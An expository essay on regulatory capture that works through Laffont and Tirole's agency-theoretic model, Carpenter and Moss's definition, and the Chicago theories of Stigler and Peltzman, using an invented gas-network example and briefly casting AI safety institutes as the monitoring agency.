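# Regulatory capture by organized interest groups: agency-theoretic models, their rivals, and what they predict for AI safety institutes

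## What regulatory capture means and who is in the model

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry, or some other organized group, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Political scientists developed the idea in the 1950s, economists formalized it in the 1970s, and commentators have since applied it to most large failures of oversight, including the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill in 2010. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that claims of capture go far beyond the evidence. Agency-theoretic models, one family of economic models, reduce capture to a fairly simple situation in which an agency has learned something that a company would pay to keep quiet.

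Suppose, with invented figures, that a company owns the only gas network in a region. The legislature sets the revenue the company may collect. It knows that such a network costs either $80 million or $100 million a year to run, depending on the state of the pipes, but it does not know which. Since it cannot risk the gas going off, it allows $100 million. The pipes are good, so the true cost is $80 million. An engineer at the regulatory agency works this out from the company's maintenance records. If the agency reports it, the company loses $20 million a year. If the agency writes that the inspection was inconclusive, nothing changes, and nobody in the legislature can tell this inspection from the many that really are inconclusive.

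### Legislature, agency, firm

The economists Laffont and Tirole (1988) model these three parties formally in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*. The legislature (Congress, in their American setting) makes the rules and controls funding. The agency investigates the firm and reports to the legislature. The firm produces the gas and knows its own costs better than anyone else.

The legislature delegates to the agency because the agency has the time, money and expertise to study the firm, and the legislature does not. The legislature can cut the agency's budget, reorganize it, abolish it or call its head to an embarrassing hearing, and in the model it also dictates regulatory policy. Because the legislature lacks only information, all the agency can offer an interest group in return for favors is to hide what it has learned from the legislature.

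In these models, economists call the legislature the principal, the agency the supervisor and the firm the agent. New readers often confuse the agent with the agency.

The three-level scheme comes from *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper on organizations in general that appeared in a journal in 1986. Its examples include a restaurant owner, a maître d' and a waiter, and a government, its defense department and a contractor. Earlier theory had mostly studied two levels at a time, with a boss who cannot see how hard a worker works. Adding a third person between them makes it possible for two of the three to collude against the other.

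Suppose a production engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces and reports to the owner. If the owner can see every payment that anyone makes, a flat salary leaves the engineer no reason to lie. But if the worker and the engineer can secretly trade favors, the engineer can report few faults to reduce any penalty tied to the report, and the two can share the money saved. In Tirole's starkest version, where the owner observes only that pieces arrived, the engineer's reports are worthless and the owner would not hire him. Tirole listed regulators who become too sympathetic to their industry among the cases his theory might cover.

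The 1988 model assumes that the legislature wants what is best for society as a whole, a simplification that greatly affects what the theory can explain. Laffont and Tirole concede that this is unrealistic, since interest groups lobby legislators too, but defend it as a first step.

### The terms of the bargain

The $20 million that the gas company keeps because the legislature does not know its costs is an *information rent*. A firm that alone knows its plant is dangerous can also earn an information rent, by saving the cost of making the plant safe.

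A group's *stake* is how much it gains or loses depending on what the agency reports. This is also the most it would pay to influence the report. The gas company's stake is $20 million. If the pipes had been bad, its stake would have been zero, because a truthful report would have cost it nothing. Other groups can have stakes too, such as residents who breathe a plant's smoke and want the plant to produce less.

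A *side contract* is an unofficial bargain in which a group rewards the agency for a favorable report or for silence. The gas company might let it be known that engineers who make no trouble get good jobs there later. Nobody has to write this down, and no court would enforce it. Tirole thought such bargains hold mainly because the same people deal with each other repeatedly, and partly because of social custom and a sense of honor.

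Laffont and Tirole note that cash bribes are possible but not common, and they list more likely ways for a company to influence its regulator. It can offer agency staff future jobs at the firm or its law firms. This is part of the *revolving door*, the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it regulates. For example, an engineer who audits a gas network this year might manage it three years from now. The company can also offer personal friendship, or refrain from criticizing the agency in public, which may appeal to a manager who values a quiet life. Or it can go around the agency and support elected officials who have influence over it, with campaign money or its employees' votes.

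All of these are inefficient ways to pay someone. The *transfer cost* is the share of a group's spending that never reaches the official because open payment is illegal or awkward. If the company has to spend $2 on a comfortable post that the engineer values at only $1, half is lost. In Laffont and Tirole's model, giving the agency $1 worth of benefit costs $(1 + λ), where λ is larger the harder it is to pay. A firm with a stake of $20 million can then deliver at most $20 million/(1 + λ), which is $10 million when λ is 1. λ also includes the cost of getting organized, which is small for a single company but can be enormous for a million households.

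Lastly, the evidence in these models is *hard information*, which the agency can hide but cannot fake. The maintenance records would prove the $80 million figure to anyone who read them, and an engineer who found no such records could not invent them. The agency can therefore lie only by claiming that it found nothing.

A legislature that foresees this collusion will try to prevent it. It can reward the agency for findings, or rewrite the firm's terms so that the firm has less money at stake in the report. Laffont and Tirole therefore regard visible collusion as a small part of the cost of capture, most of which comes from these precautions. On this view, the absence of scandals is weak evidence that capture costs the public nothing.

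### When a friendly decision counts as capture

Carpenter, a political scientist, and Moss, a historian of economic policy, give the most careful definition in the literature. They define capture as the result or process by which regulation, as written or applied, moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry's interest, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They use "industry" as shorthand, because a labor union or an activist group could also capture regulation.

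Someone who wants to claim capture should, on their account, do three things:

1. Offer a *defeasible* model of the public interest, meaning an account of what the regulation ought to achieve that is definite enough for evidence or argument to defeat it.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that public interest and toward the interest of the industry.
3. Show that the industry acted, and meant to bring the shift about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

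In the gas case, the yardstick might be that customers should pay what the service costs. The shift would be the run of "inconclusive" inspections of a network whose records were clear, and the action would be the job offers. If the company had made no job offers and the engineers had just never opened the records, the company would still keep its $20 million a year, but that would be bad regulation rather than capture.

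This is why an industry-friendly decision is weak evidence of capture by itself. An industry can profit from an agency's mistake, coincidence or slow bureaucratic drift, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* adds laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence as other explanations. Carpenter and Moss also cite the economist Roger Noll's remark that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. That seems to me a decisive objection to the cruder studies.

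In 1927, for example, the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. Keeping frequencies scarce favored the stations already on the air, and later writers treated the refusal as a classic case of capture. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, by Moss and Carpenter, reports that Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the historical record and found essentially no evidence that broadcasters had put improper pressure on the commission. Listeners and manufacturers had wanted the same decision, partly to keep costs down. Wallach points out in *What Is Regulatory Capture?* that the strongest support for expansion came from some of the broadcasters themselves.

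Of the three requirements, philosophers will worry about the public interest. Carpenter and Moss don't choose between defining it by the repeated verdicts of democratic majorities and defining it by the calculations of welfare economics. They ask only that scholars pick a definition and defend it. In a short RegBlog piece that ProMarket reprinted, Carpenter suggested a more workable standard, the intent of the statutes that the legislature passed. This standard helps when an agency departs from its statute, but an agency would pass if it faithfully applied a statute the industry had obtained from the legislature.

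The requirement of intent and action causes more trouble in practice. Carpenter and Moss accept that it may lead scholars to miss real cases, but they think false alarms are currently more common. Their best candidate for a full demonstration is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct agency that controlled entry into the American airline business, and they think that even there, proof that the industry caused the shift remains elusive. Wallach calls the definition exceptionally demanding and complains that some contributors to the same volume ignore it. One chapter infers capture of the US Department of Transportation from an industry's heavy and consistently successful involvement in rulemaking, without saying what the public interest was. Its data cannot distinguish capture from a business winning an argument on the merits.

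Wallach is right about that chapter, but the evidence that Carpenter and Moss require will be scarcest in the cases that the agency-theoretic models describe. Both parties to a side contract have good reason to keep it off paper, and as Tirole observed, a contractor that hires an official can always say that it wanted his talent. It therefore seems more sensible to use the three requirements to grade a claim than to reject every claim that misses one. Carpenter and Moss come close to this view when they ask scholars who have not met all three to be circumspect rather than silent.

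Capture can also either add rules or weaken them. Older writers mostly feared that established firms would obtain rules that kept competitors out. Carpenter and Moss call the opposite case *corrosive capture*, in which firms get rules weakened or feebly enforced to save money. They think this kind is now more common.

### Strong and weak capture

Establishing capture does not settle whether the public would be better off without the regulation, and Carpenter and Moss distinguish two kinds of capture on this basis. Under *weak capture*, the industry's influence makes the regulation worse, but the public is still better off with it than with no regulation. Under *strong capture*, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation, or replaced both the policy and the agency entirely.

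Moss and Carpenter put this into a simple formula. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss that capture inflicts, and η the lowest net benefit at which the regulation is worth having. Capture is weak as long as

B − K − C ≥ η

and strong once the left side drops below η. Say that a safety inspection program brings benefits of $100 million and costs $40 million, and set η at zero. If capture destroys $30 million of value, the public still comes out $30 million ahead, and the capture is weak. If capture destroys $70 million, the public is $10 million behind, and the capture is strong. The tipping point is a loss of $60 million.

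Whether capture counts as "strong" therefore depends on the program's net benefit, not just on how much the industry gets its way. A very valuable program can lose most of its value and remain weakly captured, while slight industry influence can make a barely worthwhile program strongly captured. Carpenter uses the terms more loosely in the piece that ProMarket reprinted, where strong capture means that industry in effect writes and carries out the policy. The two definitions can classify the same agency differently, and only the net-benefit definition bears on whether to abolish it.

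Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is quite rare and that some weak capture is nearly everywhere. Their judgment rests on mostly American case studies, and nobody has measured B, K and C for a representative sample of agencies. If they are right, the usual remedy for a captured agency is to repair it. Even strong capture need not lead to deregulation, because where the industry has hollowed out rules that the public needs, the remedy may be a new agency with better rules.

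### What moves regulators, and what would protect them

The definition doesn't cover how the industry gets its way. Rival accounts of capture disagree about what influences regulators and what would protect them from capture, and an account's answer to one question largely determines its answer to the other.

The engineer who wrote "inconclusive" may have wanted a job at the gas company. In that case, a reward for findings might work, or a ban on such jobs, though Laffont and Tirole note that a ban is costly where few people have the expertise. If he had seen only the figures that the company chose to give him, a reward for disclosure would be useless because he had nothing to disclose, and the agency would need its own instruments and analysts. If years of working with the company's staff had led him to see the network as they do, he would have sincerely believed his report, and a ban on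 jobs would not change that belief. If he feared that the company would sue or campaign against him, he needed protection from retaliation. He may also have been following a politician's orders, or protecting the agency's reputation after an earlier inspection went wrong.

Some remedies help under one account and do harm under another. Making an agency more independent of elected politicians protects it when they order it to go easy on a firm, but weakens the legislature's control when the agency stays silent in exchange for rewards. Choosing a remedy therefore requires knowing which account is true of which agencies.

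An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, usually without the power to block their release. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. The American institute (the US center in this report) also began as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and was called CAISSI by October 2026. An institute of this kind has the agency's role in the three-level scheme because it can learn things about a company's model that the government does not know and the company might prefer to keep quiet.

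## The Chicago view: regulation goes to the best organized bidder

In 1962 the economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland studied the regulation of American electric utilities and found no evidence that it had lowered prices for consumers. For a while Stigler argued that regulators could achieve little in an economy as competitive as America's. He gradually gave up this view as more studies appeared, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues write in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* that he then asked why regulation exists and persists if it fails at its stated purpose.

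Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries generally acquire their regulation, which then operates mainly for their benefit. He thought the same theory could explain burdensome exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey.

### What industries buy and how they pay

A government can tax people and forbid them to do things, which no company can lawfully do. Stigler thought almost any industry would like to use this power to coerce. An industry might ask for a cash subsidy, limits on new competitors, action against substitutes (butter producers want margarine suppressed), or legally enforced prices. He expected every industry with enough political power to seek control of entry, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. The number of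 licensed interstate road carriers fell from about 20,600 in 1946 to about 15,900 in 1966, although road freight grew enormously and thousands of truckers applied for licenses each year.

Such favors cost the public more than the industry gains, so it isn't obvious why a democracy would grant them. Take an invented rule that costs each of 100 million people $5 a year and brings 50 companies $5 million each. The public loses $500 million, the companies gain $250 million, and an informed vote would kill the rule. But nobody will spend an evening reading about freight licenses to save $5, and there is no vote on freight licenses anyway. People choose a representative every few years on a whole bundle of issues. Each company, with $5 million at stake, has every reason to hire a lobbyist. (Stigler drew here on Mancur Olson's work on why small groups organize more easily.)

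This doesn't require especially wicked politicians. If a representative turned down ten large industries, all ten would work for his opponent, and the people he had saved $5 would not notice. An industry that wants regulation offers "the two things a party needs: votes and resources", and resources include campaign money, fundraising help and jobs for party workers.

The best argument for this view is the pattern of regulation it explains. Posner (1974), a sympathetic Chicago law professor, observes in his survey *Theories of Economic Regulation* that regulation did not cluster in industries prone to monopoly or pollution, as it would have if governments regulated to correct market failures. Governments controlled prices or entry in trucking, taxis and airlines, where few economists could see a need. Railroads supported the 1887 act that regulated them because selective discounts were undermining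 their cartels, and AT&T pressed for state regulation of telephones to end competition. Posner concedes that other groups supported these laws too.

### The tests on trucks and licenses

By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railroads. Stigler asked whether the limits followed the interests of the groups concerned. Farmers with trucks would want high limits. Railroads would want low ones, but would care less where their average haul was long, since trucks competed poorly over long distances. The public would worry about damage to roads, and would accept heavier trucks where more roads had a good surface. He regressed each state's limit on measures of farm truck ownership, average rail haul and road surface, separately for four-wheel and six-wheel trucks.

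For four-wheel trucks, all three measures mattered, and together they accounted for half of the variation in weight limits among 48 states. An extra 100 miles on the average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher, at a time when many states set theirs at 24,000 pounds. For six-wheel trucks, the three measures accounted for only a quarter of the variation, and road quality was not statistically significant, although Stigler describes all three as significant in the text. His most striking evidence is a rule in Texas and Louisiana that is hard to explain as a way to protect roads. A truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with trains.

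The licensing study examined when each state first required a license for 11 occupations, from barbers to physicians. A large occupation has more votes, and one concentrated in cities is easier to organize, so both kinds should have obtained licensing earlier. Nine of the 22 estimates were statistically significant, all in the expected direction. The other 13 were often in the opposite direction. When Stigler pooled the occupations, only concentration in cities mattered. He called the results "not robust".

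Stigler also compared ten licensed professions with seven unlicensed ones. Members of the licensed professions earned more (about $8,700 a year on average, against $5,800), and far fewer of them worked for businesses, which would have reason to resist licensing. However, licensing may itself have raised those incomes, and Stigler could only assume they were already higher before it.

An essay in ProMarket calls this evidence crude and notes that Stigler ran only the most basic regressions, with no robustness checks. The evidence also falls well short of the standard that Carpenter and Moss later set for a claim of capture. Stigler never specifies what weight limit would have served the public interest, so his regression cannot show that the railroads moved the limits away from that level. The one public-interest measure he included, road quality, predicts the four-wheel limits at least as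 well as the railroad measure does. He also documents no lobbying by railroads, and even in Texas and Louisiana he infers it from the terms of the rule. States may have licensed city occupations early because people in a large city could not easily learn which doctor was a quack.

### Peltzman's politician

In Stigler's account, one group wins the political auction and takes the benefit. His Chicago colleague Peltzman (1976) expressed the theory mathematically in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* and found that the winner would have to share the benefit.

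Peltzman's politician wants the largest possible majority. If n out of N voters benefit from a regulation, that majority is

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

where f is the net probability that a beneficiary supports the politician, and h is the net probability that anyone else opposes him. Support rises with what each beneficiary gains, after subtracting what the group spends on organizing and lobbying. Opposition rises with what the others lose, and falls with the money spent on persuading them. If voters have trouble noticing their gains and losses, the politician does best by favoring a small group at the expense of a large one, as Stigler had argued. But one of Stigler's claims turned out not to follow. Higher organizing costs can either shrink the winning group or enlarge it.

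When setting a regulated price, the politician weighs the support he gains from the industry's profit against the support he loses from consumers. Peltzman described this trade-off in general terms, but a simple special case shows how it works.

Let consumers buy q = 1 − p units at price p, and let the product cost nothing to make. Profit is p(1 − p). Consumer surplus, the amount by which buyers value the product above what they pay for it, is (1 − p)²/2. A competitive industry would charge 0 and a monopolist 0.5. A politician who puts weight w on profit and 1 − w on consumer surplus maximizes

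w·p(1 − p) + (1 − w)·(1 − p)²/2

Raising the price slightly changes this total at the rate w(1 − 2p) − (1 − w)(1 − p). At the best price that rate is zero, which gives

p = (2w − 1)/(3w − 1)

for any w above one half. (At one half or below, the politician keeps the price at 0.) With w = 0.6 the price is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

| Price | Profit | Consumer surplus | Political support at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
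| 0 (competition) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| 0.25 (politician's choice) | 0.188 | 0.281 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 (monopoly) | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.200 |

The politician sets the price below the monopoly level because a small cut from that level costs the industry almost nothing, while buyers gain on every unit. Even a politician with w = 0.9 would choose a price of about 0.47. An industry therefore gets the full monopoly price only if the politician gives consumers no weight.

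The table also suggests which industries politicians have reason to regulate. Moving the price to 0.25 from either extreme gains this politician 0.025 in support, but if a few large rivals already charged about 0.25, he would gain nothing by regulating them. Peltzman thought this might explain why governments regulated both natural monopolies such as telephones and competitive trades such as taxicabs. He admitted it did not explain why they left so many other competitive trades alone.

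Peltzman also predicted changes over time. Suppose the unit cost in the example rises from 0 to 0.2. An unregulated monopolist would raise the price by 0.10, from 0.5 to 0.6. The politician would raise it by 0.15, from 0.25 to 0.40, so consumers would absorb more of the shock than under the monopolist. In general, Peltzman expected regulation to lean toward producers in a slump and toward consumers in a boom.

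Peltzman tested one implication on airline fares. Flying costs less per mile on longer routes. A politician would want to spread that saving among all passengers, so the mark-up over cost should keep rising with distance. A cartel interested only in profit would have let the mark-up rise much more slowly beyond about 600 miles, where trains and cars stopped being serious competitors. On 29 routes in 1968, the mark-up rose just as steeply above 600 miles as below, which favors the political model. By 1974 the pattern had disappeared because the Civil Aeronautics Board had switched to fares that followed costs. Peltzman wrote that he would not pretend his model explained the change.

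### Can any outcome count against the theory?

Two years before Peltzman's paper, Posner complained that the Chicago theory was "so spongy that virtually any observations can be reconciled with it". Farmers enjoyed a great deal of protection even though they are numerous and should be hard to organize, but a defender can reply that 10,000 members need give only $1 each to match ten companies that give $1,000 each. A local telephone monopoly should hardly need the government's help, but a defender can reply that it wants the law to keep newcomers out. American carmakers failed to stop safety and emission rules despite an apparently ideal combination of few companies and a huge workforce with votes. This doesn't refute the theory either, because such a small group of companies can collude privately and so needs favorable regulation less.

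Posner concluded that the theory was at best a list of criteria relevant to predicting who would get favorable laws. He knew of only three studies that had really tested it, and in his view only the truck study clearly supported it. Researchers had also picked industries that looked captured at first glance and had largely ignored the new consumer-protection laws.

Peltzman's model addresses this complaint only in part. In the worked example, every price from 0 to 0.5 is the right choice for some value of w, and nobody can observe w. An economist who sees a price of 0.25 can always say afterwards that w must have been 0.6. Peltzman's defense was that economists also take consumers' tastes as given and predict how people respond when prices or incomes change. That is reasonable, but it means that only predictions about changes can be proved wrong, and he acknowledged that his paper contained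 almost no tests of them. He did make a rough comparison of railroad and utility shares before and after regulation began. The shares became less risky, as he had predicted, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

### Deregulation and Peltzman's reply

Starting in the 1970s, Congress freed airlines, trucking and railroads from most controls on prices and entry, and it eventually abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Interstate Commerce Commission. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that industries acquire and keep regulation because they are better organized than their customers.

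In his essay for the anniversary collection that Lancieri and colleagues published, Peltzman recalls seeing the first attempt at deregulation fail. In 1970–71 he served on a White House committee that wanted more competition in surface freight. Gerald Ford, then House minority leader, told the committee to drop the idea because most of the 435 congressional districts contained a few trucking companies and a branch of the Teamsters, the truckers' union. In 1975 Ford, by then president, made transport deregulation a top priority for his economic advisers. Within five years, everything on the committee's 1971 agenda had become law.

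Peltzman argues that the status quo had become too expensive. The Penn Central railroad had collapsed, and after nationalizing it Congress had to cover losses of several billion dollars. Inflation had also made it politically valuable to point to an industry where prices were falling. This explanation fits the railroads well, since their regulated profits had already disappeared, but it fits trucking less well. By Peltzman's own account, truckers and their unionized workers were the main beneficiaries of the old rules and failed to keep them despite lobbying hard.

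Peltzman now concedes that industries often, and perhaps mainly, resist new regulation, as they did in the Progressive Era, under the New Deal and in the 1970s, and that economists still have no good theory of why regulation begins or ends. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes him as saying that capture theory seems to fit trucking and occupational licensing but soon ran into problems, of which environmental regulation is perhaps the most prominent. He still defends the narrower claim that once a regulation is in place, the industry will be heard, and any other group that wants a say will have to organize and apply its own pressure. The evidence supports that claim much better than it supports Stigler's original rule.

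### Who is the seller?

Even the narrower claim gives the agency little independent role. Stigler thought criticizing the Interstate Commerce Commission for favoring railroads made no more sense than criticizing a grocery chain for selling groceries, since commissioners respond to their political support. Posner suggested that the typical agency works fairly efficiently toward goals set by the legislature, often bad ones, and he stressed that it must ask the legislature for money every year. Peltzman modeled regulation as if voters controlled it directly. In all three accounts, the industry gets its policy from politicians in exchange for political support, and the agency carries it out.

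In the example of the gas network with good pipes, this would mean that the legislature allows the company $100 million because it values the company's support more than the customers' $20 million. It would do so knowingly, and the engineer with the maintenance records would have nothing to sell. Some regulation may well work like this. But a legislature that wanted cheap gas would not tolerate an agency that took the company's side unless something kept it from finding out. Posner notes that a busy legislature cannot watch every agency it has created, but neither he nor Peltzman built that limit into the economic theory. Without that limit, the theory cannot explain why a legislature would ever let a company buy its agency.

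## The agency-theoretic view: how a firm buys an agency's silence

Posner's busy legislature, which cannot watch every agency it has created, is the starting point of the model that Laffont and Tirole circulated in 1988 and published in 1991. They ask how a legislature that wants cheap gas should pay the company and the agency if it knows that the company may try to buy the agency's silence. Their basic case is *producer protection*, in which only the regulated company can organize to influence the agency. (They add residents and consumers afterwards.)

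### What a company can hide when its accounts are open

So far the legislature has not known whether the gas network costs $80 million or $100 million a year to run. The company's accounts don't settle the question, because managers can influence what they show. A reported cost of $100 million could reflect bad pipes and hard-working managers, or good pipes and managers who make little effort.

Laffont and Tirole express this by splitting the company's cost into two parts. The derivation is simplest if the company supplies a fixed amount, as in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the scientific background to Tirole's Nobel prize. The cost is then

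C = β − e

where β is what the network would cost if the managers made no effort to save money, and e is the amount they save. To keep the earlier figures, let β be $120 million with good pipes and $140 million with bad ones, and let fully diligent managers save $40 million. The gap between the two values of β is Δβ, here $20 million. The legislature sees C but neither β nor e, and it believes that the pipes are good with probability ν.

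Managers dislike the work of saving money, and ψ(e) is the sum that would compensate them for it. Each further dollar saved adds more to ψ(e) than the last. The state collects the gas bills, reimburses the company's spending and adds a payment t, which leaves the company a profit of t − ψ(e). If that profit is negative, the company refuses to take part.

A legislature that knew β would ask for effort up to the point where the managers would need one dollar in compensation for saving one more dollar, or ψ'(e) = 1. It would set t equal to ψ(e), leaving the company no profit.

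Now let the legislature not know β. Suppose that saving $40 million costs the managers the equivalent of $20 million, and that saving $20 million costs them only $5 million. To get a company with bad pipes to bring its bill down to $100 million, the legislature must pay it $20 million for the effort. A company with good pipes can accept the same terms. It reaches $100 million by saving only $20 million, which costs its managers $5 million, and it keeps the other $15 million. In general, the company with good pipes can keep

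Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ)

where e is the effort that the legislature asks of a company with *bad* pipes. This is the information rent, and the legislature has to leave a company with good pipes at least this much profit if it wants the company to admit that its pipes are good. It is less than the $20 million of the earlier example because there the legislature simply allowed a fixed sum. Here a company that poses as a high-cost one must actually run up the high bill.

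The legislature can shrink the rent by asking less of companies with bad pipes. If it asked them to cut the bill only to $110 million, the rent would fall from $15 million to $10 million. But a network whose pipes really are bad would then cost $10 million more to run than necessary.

Economists call contract terms *high-powered* if the company bears most of any extra cost it runs up, and *low-powered* if the state reimburses most of it. A fixed-price contract is the most high-powered, and the least is a cost-plus contract, which reimburses everything and gives managers no reason to save. In Laffont and Tirole's 1986 model, which did not yet include an agency, β can take any value in a range. The legislature does best by letting the company announce the cost it expects and then paying a lump sum plus a share of any overrun. The most efficient company gets a fixed price, and every other company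 gets partial reimbursement.

Some evidence fits this trade-off between effort and rent. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites studies that compare telephone companies under price caps, which are high-powered, with companies under older rules that let prices follow costs. On average, the companies under caps charged less and reported higher profits. The Academy warns that efficient companies may be the ones that choose high-powered terms, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of those terms.

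### The price of silence

A rent isn't a pure loss to society, since the company's owners are members of the public too. The loss comes from the taxes that pay for it, because taxes discourage useful activity. Let λ be this cost of public funds, so that raising $1 costs society $(1 + λ). Laffont and Tirole put λ at about 0.3 for the United States. (The transfer cost, written as λ when it first came up, is λf from here on, with f for the firm.)

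Without an agency, the legislature sets e so that the gain from a little more effort, if the pipes are bad, equals the cost of a slightly larger rent, if they are good:

ψ'(e) = 1 − [λ/(1+λ)]·[ν/(1−ν)]·Φ'(e)

The likelier the pipes are to be good, the less effort the legislature asks of a company that claims they are bad.

The agency now enters the model. Its engineer finds proof of the true state of the pipes with probability ζ, and otherwise finds nothing. Laffont and Tirole treat ζ as fixed by the agency's budget for investigation, so the engineer's diligence doesn't affect it. As before, he can hide proof but cannot invent it.

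The company is happy for the legislature to see proof that its pipes are bad. If the proof shows good pipes, the legislature will demand full effort and leave the company no profit, whereas the company would keep a profit of Φ(e) if the agency stayed silent. The company therefore stands to lose Φ(e) from such a report, and that amount depends on the terms the legislature offers when the agency reports nothing.

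A flat salary is enough to keep the engineer honest if the company cannot reward him. If it can, the cost of making the transfer means it can deliver at most Φ(e)/(1 + λf). Buying silence is not worthwhile for the company if the legislature pays the agency at least that much for proof of good pipes. The legislature will pay exactly that amount for such proof and nothing extra for any other report, since no one has a reason to suppress the others.

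Laffont and Tirole prove that letting the company pay the engineer doesn't save the taxpayer money. Suppose the company pays him. The legislature could instead pay him the same amount itself and cut its payment to the company by everything the company had been spending on him, including whatever was lost in the transfer. The engineer and the company would be as well off as before, and the taxpayer would save what had been lost. The legislature can therefore do no better than a *collusion-proof* arrangement, meaning one under which no side contract is worth making.

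The reward is cheaper if the stake is smaller, so the legislature now has a second reason to reduce the rent. It sets e where

(1−ζ)(1−ν)(1+λ)·[1 − ψ'(e)] = λν·[(1−ζ) + ζ/(1+λf)]·Φ'(e)

The left side is the benefit of a little more effort, which arises only if the pipes are bad and the agency has found nothing. The right side is the tax cost when the pipes are good. If the agency found nothing, the company keeps a larger rent. If it found proof, the legislature owes the agency a larger reward. Rearranging gives

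ψ'(e) = 1 − [λ/(1+λ)]·[ν/(1−ν)]·[1 + ζ/((1−ζ)(1+λf))]·Φ'(e)

Only the third bracket is new. It equals 1 if λf is infinite, meaning the firm cannot pay the agency, and exceeds 1 otherwise, so the threat of capture always lowers the effort the legislature asks for.

### The gas network in numbers

If we measure money in units of $40 million, the figures used so far give ψ(e) = e²/2 and Δβ = 0.5, so Φ(e) = 0.5e − 0.125 and Φ'(e) = 0.5. We also assume that the pipes are good half the time and the engineer finds proof half the time (ν = ζ = 0.5), that the company spends $1.50 for each dollar of benefit to the engineer (λf = 0.5), and that λ = 0.3.

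If the company cannot pay the agency, the effort is

e = 1 − (0.3/1.3) × 1 × 0.5 = 0.885

and the rent is 0.317. If it can, the third bracket becomes 1 + 0.5/(0.5 × 1.5) = 1.667, effort falls to 0.808 and the rent to 0.279. The reward for proof of good pipes is 0.279/1.5 = 0.186.

The table shows these results in millions of dollars and adds two cases for comparison. Its last column gives society's expected annual loss compared with the outcome under a legislature that knows everything, excluding the agency's ordinary salary.

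| Situation | Savings asked of a company with bad pipes | Rent with good pipes if nobody proves it | Reward for proof of good pipes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agency | 35.4 | 12.7 | – | 2.08 |
| Agency that the company cannot pay | 35.4 | 12.7 | 0 | 1.04 |
| Company can pay, with waste (λf = 0.5) | 32.3 | 11.2 | 7.4 | 1.63 |
| Company can pay without waste (λf = 0) | 30.8 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 1.90 |

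An agency that the company cannot pay off is worth $1.04 million a year here, the difference between the first two rows. If the company can pay with waste, the agency is worth only about $0.44 million. The possibility of a side contract removes more than half of the agency's value, even though the company never pays the engineer anything.

### Smaller stakes and weaker incentives

The most general result in the Laffont and Tirole paper is that a legislature responds to the threat of capture by reducing what interest groups have at stake. In the producer protection case, it does this by giving the company low-powered incentives. At an effort of 0.885, the managers of a network with bad pipes work as hard as if they bore 88 cents of every extra dollar they spent. The threat of capture lowers this to 81 cents. In the full version, where the company can also vary how much it sells, the weaker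 effort raises the cost of each unit and therefore the price consumers pay.

This is the paper's best-known conclusion, but it matters little in the example. Of the extra $0.60 million a year that the threat costs society, about $0.56 million is the tax cost of the reward. If the legislature had left the contract unchanged and paid the larger reward of $8.5 million, the expected loss would have been $1.67 million instead of $1.63 million.

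The contract changes more when the agency is better at finding proof. If the engineer found proof three times out of four instead of half the time, the legislature would ask a company with bad pipes to save only $26.2 million. It would owe rewards more often, which would make a small stake more valuable, and it would rarely use the weak contract because the agency would rarely find nothing. Without the threat of capture, ζ would not affect the contract. A legislature that gives its inspectors a bigger budget should therefore also weaken the terms it offers when they find nothing.

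The company's ability to reward the engineer lowers its rent from $12.7 million to $11.2 million, and it gets nothing in exchange. The rent rises again as λf rises, so the company would gain from a law that made it harder to hire former inspectors. This result assumes that the legislature foresees the danger of capture and rewrites the contract in advance. If the legislature kept the old contract and paid the engineer a flat salary, the company could buy his silence and keep most of the $12.7 million even when he had the proof. A company's view of a hiring restriction should therefore depend on whether it expects the legislature to foresee capture.

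### If the legislature cannot pay for findings

The reward is the least practical part of the scheme, because few governments would pay a team of inspectors $7.4 million for finding good pipes. A legislature could instead reward them with promotions or through the agency's budget, which Laffont and Tirole count among the legislature's means of control. But a promotion is worth far less than $7.4 million to most engineers, and a bigger agency budget isn't paid to them personally.

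Suppose civil-service rules allow only a flat salary. The legislature can then make silence worthless to the company only by leaving it no rent to protect, which means a pure cost-plus contract whenever the agency finds nothing. In the example, that would cost society $6.5 million a year. The legislature would do better to assume the company will buy the engineer's silence and write the contract accordingly. If a trivial favor is enough to buy it, the expected loss is $1.90 million, as in the last row of the table. This is still slightly better than having no agency, because even an engineer the company has bought will report proof of bad pipes.

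The legislature could also make silence less valuable by promising to leave the company some profit even after the agency proves that the company's pipes are good. In the basic model this is wasteful, since each dollar of profit left to the company reduces the agency's reward by only 1/(1 + λf) dollars. Laffont and Tirole note that it can be worthwhile if the parties sign their contracts before they know the state of the pipes and the agency dislikes risk much more than the company does. The agency's reward depends on what it happens to find, and a very cautious official places little value on such a gamble. The promise also looks more attractive than the basic model suggests where the law caps rewards.

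### Do low-powered contracts show a threat of capture?

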